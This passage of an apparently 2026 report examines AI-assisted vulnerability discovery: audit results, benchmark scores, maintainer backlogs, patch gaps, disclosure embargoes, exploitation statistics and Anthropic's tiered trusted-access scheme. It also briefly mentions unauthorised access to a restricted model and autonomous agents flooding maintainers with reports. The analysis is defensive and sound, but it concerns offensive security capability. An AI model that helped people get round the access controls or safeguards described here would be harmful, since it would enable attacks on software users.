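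A few partners have published separate figures. daily.dev, summarising Anthropic's first progress report in May, says the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, with a lower false positive rate than human testers. The summary doesn't specify how many were security flaws.

The effects of Microsoft's self-audit are visible in its monthly updates. CyberScoop reported that the July 2026 update covered 622 vulnerabilities, the most ever. According to the security company Brinqa, Microsoft had confirmed five days earlier that findings from MDASH, its AI scanning system, now contribute to its patches, and had told customers to expect larger updates. Microsoft has also scanned its software with Mythos. According to Techzine, it said that its patches would "continue trending larger for some time".

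The figure of 622 is less informative than Mozilla's figures because it doesn't show which flaws MDASH found. Brinqa adds that attackers were already exploiting two of the flaws in the July release, one in a Microsoft login service and one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft hadn't fixed those two before attackers exploited them, even though it had its own scanning system and early access to Mythos.

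### Which kinds of flaw does AI find?

A Google analysis published in September 2026 found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to enable remote code execution (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). Remote code execution is among the worst things a flaw can allow, because it lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine from a distance.

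The models may be especially good at finding such flaws, but people also choose where the models look. Mozilla began by asking for sandbox escapes, and it still selects files using both human judgement and automated signals. Owners who point their scanners at the most dangerous code will find more dangerous flaws, even if the scanners find every kind equally well. Google's result therefore doesn't show that a scanner will be good at checking the café chain's refund rules.

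Attackers have not made much use of AI-found flaws. CyberScoop reported that Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined the first half of 2026 and said the data did not suggest AI-discovered flaws were more likely to be exploited than others. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

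Garrity's result doesn't contradict Google's, because Google measured what a flaw would let an attacker do, while VulnCheck counted what attackers did. The low count may mean that many of the flaws matter little in practice. It may also mean that owners patched them before attackers knew about them, and a successful audit would produce a count near zero for that reason. The count is also early, because neither Glasswing, which began in April, nor MDASH, which Microsoft unveiled in May, ran for the full half-year.

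### How do agents perform when the answer is known?

Mozilla can't count the flaws it missed. Researchers can measure how often an agent misses flaws by giving it software with a flaw they already know about. CyberChainBench, which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026, does this using 541 thefts from smart contracts between 2020 and 2026. It tests detection, exploitation and patching separately. An agent running GPT-5.5 had the best overall results.

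| Task | What the agent receives | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The contract's address and a date before the theft | Accuracy in identifying the faulty function and the type of flaw | 37.5% |
| Exploitation | The same, plus the function and type of flaw | Average share of the original thief's profit | 43.7% |
| Patching | The same, plus a record of the original attack | Patches that stop the attack and keep ordinary use working | 23.4% |

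The agent gets more help with exploitation than with detection, which may be why exploitation looks easier in the table. Someone attacking an unfamiliar contract would have to detect the flaw first. The detection score also slightly understates how useful the agent would be to an owner. GPT-5.5 named the correct function in 50.8% of cases, and a programmer who knows the code might recognise the flaw from that alone.

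Patching was the hardest task, even though agents had repaired more than 80% of flaws in CyberGym-E2E. The main reason is probably the stricter check. Huang and colleagues replay the original attack against each patched contract, and the attack must fail. They then replay honest users' past transactions, which must still succeed, so a patch can't pass by blocking everyone. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 45 of 94 cases, but only 22 of those patches also left the honest transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 93 cases but kept the contract usable in only one.

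The patching test covers only 94 of the 541 cases because most of the contracts had no mechanism for replacing their code. In 388 cases (72%), the owner could not have installed even a perfect patch, so an audit was useful only before release.

CyberChainBench puts the agent in an outsider's position. The agent has no design documents, and for about a fifth of the contracts it has only the compiled program, not the source code. An owner's agent would have the design documents and the source code, so it should do better. But the thefts are public, so some models may remember them from training. Stronger successors to the tested models have also come out since June.

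EVMbench, an earlier benchmark with the same three tasks, is closer to an audit before release than CyberChainBench is. Huang and colleagues describe it as a set of 117 flaws from audit competitions, where reviewers compete to find flaws in a project's code. The agent receives the source code and tests its exploits on an empty private blockchain. CyberChainBench instead recreates the real blockchain as it was before the theft, with its balances, prices and neighbouring contracts. Some attacks, such as those that manipulate a price in another contract, work only under those conditions, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

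Human reviewers had already caught every flaw in EVMbench, so it can't show how well agents handle flaws that reviewers miss. Real thefts are a better source of such flaws. SCONE-bench, the collection behind the scan of live contracts described earlier, uses real thefts but tests only exploitation.

CyberGym scores are far higher, at over 85% according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), but agents in its main task get a description of the flaw. The chance that an owner's scan would find any given flaw is far lower than 85%.

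### What does a clean result leave open?

Companies often describe a scanner's quality by the share of its reports that are correct. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that 94.2% of the open-source findings that external reviewers had checked were correct. This rate accounts for false positives but not for false negatives, the flaws a scanner misses.

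Suppose a scanner reports ten flaws in the café's app and nine are real, so 90% of its reports are correct. If the app contains 30 real flaws, the scanner has missed 21, or 70% of them. If a second scanner reported only the three most obvious flaws, all its reports would be correct, but it would miss 27. The café chain can check whether each reported flaw is real, but that doesn't show how many flaws the scanner has missed.

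Self-audits can miss a flaw for many years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two such flaws that Mythos Preview found, both now patched. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, despite that project's long history of careful review, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The other had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

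Tests can run a line of code many times and still miss a bug if they never create the conditions that trigger it. One of Mozilla's published bugs appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in the 16 bits Firefox used for the count. Fuzzers had missed it for years. An agent that reads the code can notice the limit and build a page that exceeds it, but it may miss other equally unlikely conditions.

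#### A faulty design

Some flaws lie in the design, so code that implements the design correctly can still be insecure. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or released a piece of software, and was designed to withstand future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use.

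Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

No scan of the code could have solved this problem, because even a perfect implementation of HAWK would have had the same weakness. Nobody yet depended on HAWK when the attack was found, so there were no users to warn and no signatures to replace. After adoption, every product that used the standard would have needed a new one. Outsiders found the attack, so this isn't an example of a self-audit, but it strongly supports testing designs before release.

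*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) separates classical flaws, such as arithmetic errors, from logic flaws, such as unsafe pricing formulas and faulty fee rules. The same distinction applies to everyday software. A sanitizer can catch many memory errors automatically, but someone has to know what a fair price is to recognise a bad pricing formula.

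#### A faulty deployment

A program that was sound when its owner tested it can also become unsafe when someone installs it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, lost $1.78 million after someone misconfigured its oracle, the component that supplies contracts with outside information such as prices. An AI tool had helped write a change related to the oracle, but Moonwell's own investigation didn't blame AI-written code.

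For the café chain, the equivalent would be a gift limit of €50 on the test server and €5,000 on the live one. An audit of the test copy could find no flaws in the code and still miss the mistake. The chain could reduce this risk by including the live settings in the audit and checking them again after each release.

### What if one model writes and reviews the code?

Programmers increasingly use the same model to write and check code. Do and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write smart contracts for purposes such as finance and voting. The contracts were usually tidy and worked as requested, but they often had severe flaws. Newer models may do better, but an owner still can't assume that working code is secure.

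A reviewer that shares the writer's assumptions may miss the writer's mistakes. Suppose a model writes the café's gift feature assuming that nobody cancels a gift after the friend has spent it. If the same model reviews the code, it may make the same assumption and miss the bug.

Suppose a model writes code with ten flaws. A reviewer that misses 30% of flaws at random would leave three on average. If five of the ten come from misunderstandings the reviewer shares with the model, it would miss all five and 30% of the others. That would leave an average of 6.5 flaws, more than twice as many.

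The tests of A1 offer some indirect evidence that a model's misses aren't random. In its second run, o3-pro solved 28% of the incidents it had missed in its first. If chance alone had decided which incidents it missed, it should have solved about half of them. This suggests that repeating a scan with the same model helps less than the model's average success rate implies. It doesn't prove that o3-pro had blind spots of its own, because some of those incidents may have been hard for any tool.

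A model that overlooked cancelled gifts while writing the code may still think of them when its only task is to find a way to steal money. Running the code also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, as it did when it proved the café's gift flaw. A criminal who uses the same model may miss the same flaws, but one with a different model, or a clever person without one, could still find them.

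Using a second model from another company is an easy precaution, though the two will still share some assumptions because companies train their models on much of the same public code. Writing down the café's rule that customers can't get out more than they put in helps whichever model does the review, because it no longer has to infer what the gift feature should do.

### Does an owner need an independent audit?

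A company can have its software audited by people who didn't help write it. They are less likely to share the programmers' assumptions, and a late release doesn't hurt them, whereas a programmer who has promised a feature by Friday may be tempted to call a finding unrealistic. An outside report also gives customers some evidence beyond the company's own word that it has checked.

Mozilla's experience supports this case. Its scan with Anthropic came first, and Anthropic's first batch of reports led Mozilla to build its own search system. Outside researchers had found the sandbox escapes that persuaded Mozilla to lock its prototypes. Even in April, with the new system running and more than 100 people contributing, outsiders reported 41 of the bugs Mozilla fixed.

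The reply is that outsiders know less about the software and see it less often. An owner can scan each change on the day a programmer writes it, which an auditor who visits once a year can't do. Outsiders also misjudge what counts as a flaw. They may describe the code correctly but report something the project never promised to prevent. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. By November, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

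The reply is persuasive for routine scanning, which owners can do earlier and more often than anyone else. It is weaker for design questions, because people who know the software well may see a bad rule as normal. HAWK's two years of expert review also show that independent reviewers with similar training and methods can miss a serious weakness. An outside firm that runs the owner's model on the owner's test copy would add little. The café chain would get more from an auditor who used another model, read the live settings and asked why customers need to cancel gifts.

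## What happens between finding a flaw and protecting users?

A flaw in released software endangers users until they install a fix, and a case from autumn 2026 shows how long that can take. Researchers at the security company Wiz, working with AI models from Google and OpenAI, found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes their timeline on his blog.

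| Date | Step | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz finds the flaw | 0 |
| 21 August | Wiz has confirmed it on two widely used website systems | 2 |
| 24 August | Wiz reports it to PHP's security team | 5 |
| 21 September | The team acknowledges the report and starts on a fix | 33 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix | 63 |

Finding and confirming the flaw took two days. The security team took four weeks to acknowledge the report, and another month passed before the fix came out. Everyone involved was supposed to keep the flaw secret until then, but details leaked, and Willison wrote that exploits had been circulating since the night before the release. The release protected only the websites whose operators installed it.

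### Where findings pile up

Anthropic runs a public dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in other people's open-source software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic gave these totals.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates (every distinct crash or suspected flaw) | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
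| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Findings reach maintainers by two routes. Six outside firms reproduce some of them and write reports on the ones they confirm. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes because a project has asked for unchecked findings, and these may include false positives. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the firms, so the reports are not 85% of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. The table therefore doesn't follow one group of findings that shrinks at each step, and it doesn't show that maintainers fix 1.7% of what the models find.

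That leaves about 4,100 confirmed findings that had not reached a maintainer through the firms. Some were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report others. If no finding took both routes, about another 28,000 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. Nobody knows how many of those are real. The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rest may be weaker.

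The later totals don't form a sequence either. The "patched" total includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report, so the 629 patched findings are not a subset of the 3,635 acknowledged ones. That total also doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes.

The dashboard's first figures, which Anthropic published in May, show how the backlog has changed.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
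|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those five months, the number of reports grew by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, or a little over three patches a day. The pace has not picked up since late August, when the dashboard showed 421 patches. It averaged about 3.4 a day before then and has averaged about 3.1 since. At about three a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

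Some of the reports were only days old in November, so the patched share understates what maintainers will eventually fix. The totals are also harder to compare because Anthropic found many duplicates among its reports that autumn and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026). As a result, three of the November totals were lower than October's.

Outsiders have found other problems with the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that he found the data "fishy". In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the dashboard counted 421 patches, while the detailed list behind it showed only 202. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. This wasted effort grows as findings wait to be reported.

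Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. The backlog therefore probably holds fewer emergencies than Claude's ratings imply, but a maintainer who can't trust a rating has to read the report to find out whether the flaw is urgent.

### From false reports to too many real ones

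AI first burdened maintainers with reports of flaws that did not exist. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg describes receiving eight such reports in one week at the curl project, which he leads. Some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for the project. Even at one hour per report, the low end of Aniszczyk and colleagues' estimate, eight false reports would take nearly three weeks of such a volunteer's time.

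Agents that search for flaws and report them on their own then increased the number of reports. In March 2026, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now got hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Many of the senders couldn't answer the maintainers' questions about the flaws.

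The reports have since improved, but better reports can also create more work. Bug reports to QEMU, a program that imitates a complete computer, began to climb steeply around March. One account filed 120 plausible reports within a few minutes. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, says false reports have become harder to recognise, and the project has had to debate how much effort to spend on doubtful ones because one might describe a real flaw.

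Bennée describes a bug report of nearly 4,000 words that included a test program and a persuasive analysis. After reading it for a while, he could see that corrupted data made QEMU shut down, but he couldn't tell whether that was a serious flaw and thought a specialist would have to look at it.

Nick Craig-Wood, whom Willison quotes, maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. He received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years. In the summer of 2026 he received more than 40 in a month, and about 75% of them, or some 30 reports, contained something that needed attention. He was already using AI to triage the reports and draft fixes, but they still took up a huge amount of his time.

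Craig-Wood, a maintainer, also has to wait for GitHub to assign each flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue that companies use to check whether they are affected. The wait has grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he publishes the fix while the number is still pending.

QEMU has responded by sharing the work more widely. Security reports used to go to a private address that one volunteer handled. Since June, reporters have filed them as confidential entries that all project members can read. This lets more people help with triage but also exposes unfixed flaws to more people.

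### What 99 checked reports achieved

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, and its parent company Microsoft have tried checking AI findings for maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out how to fix each flaw before anyone contacted the project, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). They spent about two days on each project. With 16 or 17 reports per project, that is about one hour per report if one researcher did the checking, or seven hours of combined work if all seven took part. Both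 figures fall within the one to eight hours that Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate for a maintainer. The pilot therefore shifted this work from maintainers to Microsoft's paid staff.

By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 12% of those Anthropic had reported. Anthropic works with 680 projects of every kind, whereas GitHub chose its six from projects it already funds. The suggested repairs probably helped too. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour. But a maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that repairs depend entirely on how much time maintainers have.

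Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release. Because open-source fixes are usually public before they are released, attackers may have been able to read some of the other 41 before ordinary users could install them.

### How a fix informs attackers

An attacker who compares the old version of a program with the patched one can search a few changed lines instead of hundreds of thousands. Users are at risk during the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when they install it.

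Researchers demonstrated the danger long before language models. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng gave their system the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs. It produced an exploit for each, usually within minutes. The system handled only a narrow range of flaws, but they argued that defenders should plan for attackers who can do the same. Microsoft was sending out updates in stages, so an attacker who received one early could use it against customers who were still waiting. One remedy the researchers discussed was to distribute encrypted patches, then release the key to everyone at once.

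Language models have made it risky even to discuss a fix before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described a case in August 2026. His project had shared a patch for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release a week or two later. Within about ten minutes, Willison reports, his website was receiving requests that tested for the kind of flaw the patch fixed.

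The ten-minute figure comes from one site, and automated scanners test public websites for common flaws all day, so the timing could be partly a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more convincing. He found that his agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*), so he could have exploited it well before the patch came out.

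This weakens the case for embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy in coordinated disclosure. An embargo depends on few outsiders finding the flaw before it ends. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* traces the older argument over secrecy. Many practitioners wanted to publish flaws immediately to force companies to act, while software makers and national response teams preferred to coordinate in private. AI gives those practitioners a new argument, because keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users if any agent can rediscover it.

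In April, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told the oss-sec mailing list (2026) that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports. He said he was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a researcher found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret (archived by Openwall, 2026).

Dropping embargoes altogether seems premature. PHP needed 58 days to release a fix after receiving Wiz's report, and publishing the flaw on the first day would have left every PHP site exposed for that whole time. An embargo's value depends on how soon attackers learn of the flaw anyway. If each day brings a 1% chance that an attacker learns of it, the chance is 44% over 58 days but only 7% over a week, so a short embargo can still work well. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports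 that Madhavapeddy himself calls for faster patches and releases, though a maintainer with 40 reports waiting would find that hard to do.

### How soon do attacks follow?

Recorded attacks rarely begin within minutes of a flaw's publication. VulnCheck identified 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups them by the time between publication in the CVE catalogue and that first evidence.

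| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited by the day of publication, or never published | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 148 | 29.9% |

For nearly a quarter of the flaws, users had no time to protect themselves before attacks began. For three in ten, attacks first appeared more than a year after publication, and most users could presumably have installed a fix long before then. A faster embargo process would not have helped those users.

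The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found no surge in attacks in the first month after publication. About 200 of the flaws published in that half-year were attacked within 31 days, much as in the two previous years. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

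Google's September analysis looks more worrying. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers' use of zero-days rose from about eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals shows that n-days rose from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6. Google's researchers suggest, only as a possibility, that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements.

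A defender's AI agent found one of the flaws in Google's data, in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of publication, and five more groups did so within a week. The discovery led to a fix, but publishing the flaw also gave attackers a way to target customers who were slow to install the fix.

The café chain has 400 cafés, and each week half of those whose tills still run the old version install the update. If an exploit appears one day after the fix, about 362 cafés are still vulnerable. If it appears after a week, 200 are, and after 30 days, about 21. The chain can push its franchisees to update faster, but it can't get them all to update on the first day.

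If the chain finds the flaw before any café has installed the program, there is no patch gap, and the chain doesn't need an embargo or a CVE number. This advantage applies only to new code. When an audit of the next version finds a flaw that has been in the program for years, as many of Mozilla's had been, the fix exposes everyone who still runs an older version, so the owner has to get the update to them quickly.

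### Why are so few of these flaws exploited?

Attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with the help of AI. Garrity combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a database from the University of California, Berkeley, and counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. By the end of June 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was 1.4%. He concluded that the effect of AI discovery so far was "real but modest".

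The figures are evidence against the fear that attackers would quickly turn most AI-found flaws into attacks. They are weaker evidence that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others, because fourteen is a small number. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.3% is the exploited share of one group of flaws. The 1.4% is the 495 newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, divided by the number of flaws published in the same six months. At least 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 1.0%, and excluding the other flaws published before 2026 would lower it further. Because AI-found flaws are mostly recent, attackers may be exploiting them slightly more often than other flaws of the same age.

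The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when they exploit more flaws. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%, so the rate fell. Google reports a rate of only 0.23%, partly because it counts exploitation differently. Anyone who uses such a percentage to argue that AI has made software safer should also give the numbers of exploited and published flaws.

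The count also leaves out much of what attackers do with AI. Researchers credit their tools when they report a flaw, but criminals don't. If an attacker finds a zero-day with an exploit generator and someone later detects the attack, the flaw is recorded as exploited but not as AI-discovered. Garrity's 1.3% therefore covers flaws that defenders found and published, and doesn't measure how often attackers find their own with AI.

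No one sees every attack, either. In November 2026, VulnCheck helped publish more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. It also set up decoy copies of the system to watch for intruders. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from 12 internet addresses. By December, none of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Without the decoys, the attacks might not have appeared in any statistics.

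OpenEMR also shows why the average is a poor guide to a single owner's risk. Attackers prefer software that many organisations expose to the internet and that holds something valuable, so a clinic that runs such software faces a much higher risk than 1.4%. Early patching and flaws that aren't worth exploiting may partly explain the low rate, but attackers may exploit other flaws later, as they did the 148 old ones.

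### The cost of haste

Installing every patch immediately helps protect against attackers who might strike within a day, but patches can break things. An update that fixes the café's refund rule might stop the tills from printing receipts, and a manager who installs it at eight in the morning will discover this while customers are waiting.

In November 2026, a series of outages hit large organisations, including Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. The NSA's outage is still a warning to other organisations, because few have more security specialists.

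Even a small risk of an outage adds up over many patches. If each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation that rushes through 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one. Testing lowers the risk per patch but takes time, during which the flaws remain unpatched.

Because few flaws are exploited, most patches can wait for a proper test. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells federal bodies to rank flaws by risk. According to Garrity, its directive asks for patches in as little as three days when there are signs of danger, such as evidence of exploitation, a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically, or a system exposed to the internet. An organisation that waited for the official list would have left its OpenEMR system open to attack for weeks. Exposure and the value of the data are better reasons to hurry than the list, which may never include the flaw.

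### When the flaw is in the cryptography

Cryptography already in use is much harder to repair than a program. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

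Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record. It saw no immediate danger. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, so users of the affected algorithms have a safe replacement.

Switching algorithms is the hard part. The café chain can correct its refund rule alone, but a program that encrypts a message must use an algorithm that the receiving program also understands. Browsers, banks, phones and payment terminals all have to support the new standard before anyone can turn the old one off. Some devices can't be updated and need replacing. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement.

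The two companies also faced Madhavapeddy's problem on a larger scale. They had to tell people to hurry without telling attackers where to look, but even the announcement reveals that a weakness exists. The secrecy may hold better for now than it did for OCaml, because the discovery required models that the public can't use. That protection will weaken as other developers build comparable models. Meanwhile, owners of affected systems can't check which parts are weak, so they have to plan to replace all the older cryptography.

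Even a quick switch comes too late for some data. An attacker who recorded encrypted messages years ago still has those copies, and no update can protect them. If the weakness eventually allows someone to decrypt them, only messages whose senders used stronger encryption from the start will stay safe.

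## Who may use the strongest tools, and how is that checked?

Someone who asks an AI model to make a café voucher work twice may be testing the app or planning to cheat the café, and the model receives the same code and request either way. AI companies have therefore begun to look for evidence outside the conversation before letting people use their strongest models for security work. In a trusted access scheme, a company loosens its safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This lets the companies influence which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out in June.

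A company can control how its tools are used in roughly five ways. It can check who the user is, for example by asking for a passport, and it can ask what the work is for. It can block some actions whatever the reason, such as locking a hospital's files for ransom. It can limit what the user receives, for example by sending a list of flaws and suggested repairs without letting the user instruct the model. Afterwards, it can search its records for misuse and withdraw access. None of these is enough alone, since a criminal can hold a genuine passport and anyone can invent a purpose.

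### Anthropic's three tiers

The safeguards on Anthropic's general models block most security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Under the current rules in its *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use these models without approval to review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts. The October version of that document also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code.

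The café's programmers can therefore have Claude check the gift feature for mistakes without applying for anything. They are more likely to be blocked when they ask it to prove that a flaw is real. People whose work is blocked can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic merged with Project Glasswing on 6 October 2026. All three tiers of the merged program include Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for security work.

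| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, triaging and confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
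| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of testing credentials | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that take a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, but this rule probably has limited effect because most criminals are unlikely to reveal their intent.

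Anthropic can check some of the evidence applicants provide, but it must take some claims largely on trust. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team can show a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also show evidence of its testers' skill, such as qualifications or published research. Anthropic prefers links to public registers and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But the applicant only has to attest that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and limits their outgoing network connections.

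Anthropic also considers who will benefit from the work and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

A passport check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account a month later. In April, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, members will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys and will need a login method that resists phishing.

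Anthropic also enforces the limits on the number of users. If an organisation on the developer platform exceeds the limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count as users, so a company can't get around the limit by making everyone an administrator.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain data about their use so it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated checks flag. Organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a version that lets eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For other members, Anthropic may hold another copy of the findings.

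### A maintainer, a software firm and a grid operator

Suppose a volunteer called Priya maintains the photo library that the café's app uses. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid Claude plan, identity documents and a description of her security work, and can expect a decision in about two days. If she is approved, she can use Claude to check whether a reported flaw is real.

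Priya can't get Red Team Access, the tier that covers exploit development. In practice, it may be hard to tell where exploit development begins. An input that crashes her library confirms a flaw, and turning that crash into control of someone's phone is clearly exploit development, but there are many steps in between. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block work that a member's tier allows. But maintainers can often skip the later steps, as Mozilla did in its audit of Firefox.

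The firm that writes the café's till software can give Defense Access to its security staff and to programmers who regularly do security work. Every tier covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. To develop exploits, the firm needs an in-house testing team that qualifies for Red Team Access. If it relies on outside testers, their company has to apply.

An established testing company can qualify if it has an industry accreditation or was recently credited with finding a published flaw. A smaller company without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Both kinds of company need separate approval to work for clients.

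The same rule applies if the till firm offers to audit the café chain's servers, because those belong to a customer. The firm would have to register the audit as a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and review the report, and the chain receives only that report. If the firm wants to sell a scanner instead, it can apply under Defense Access, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

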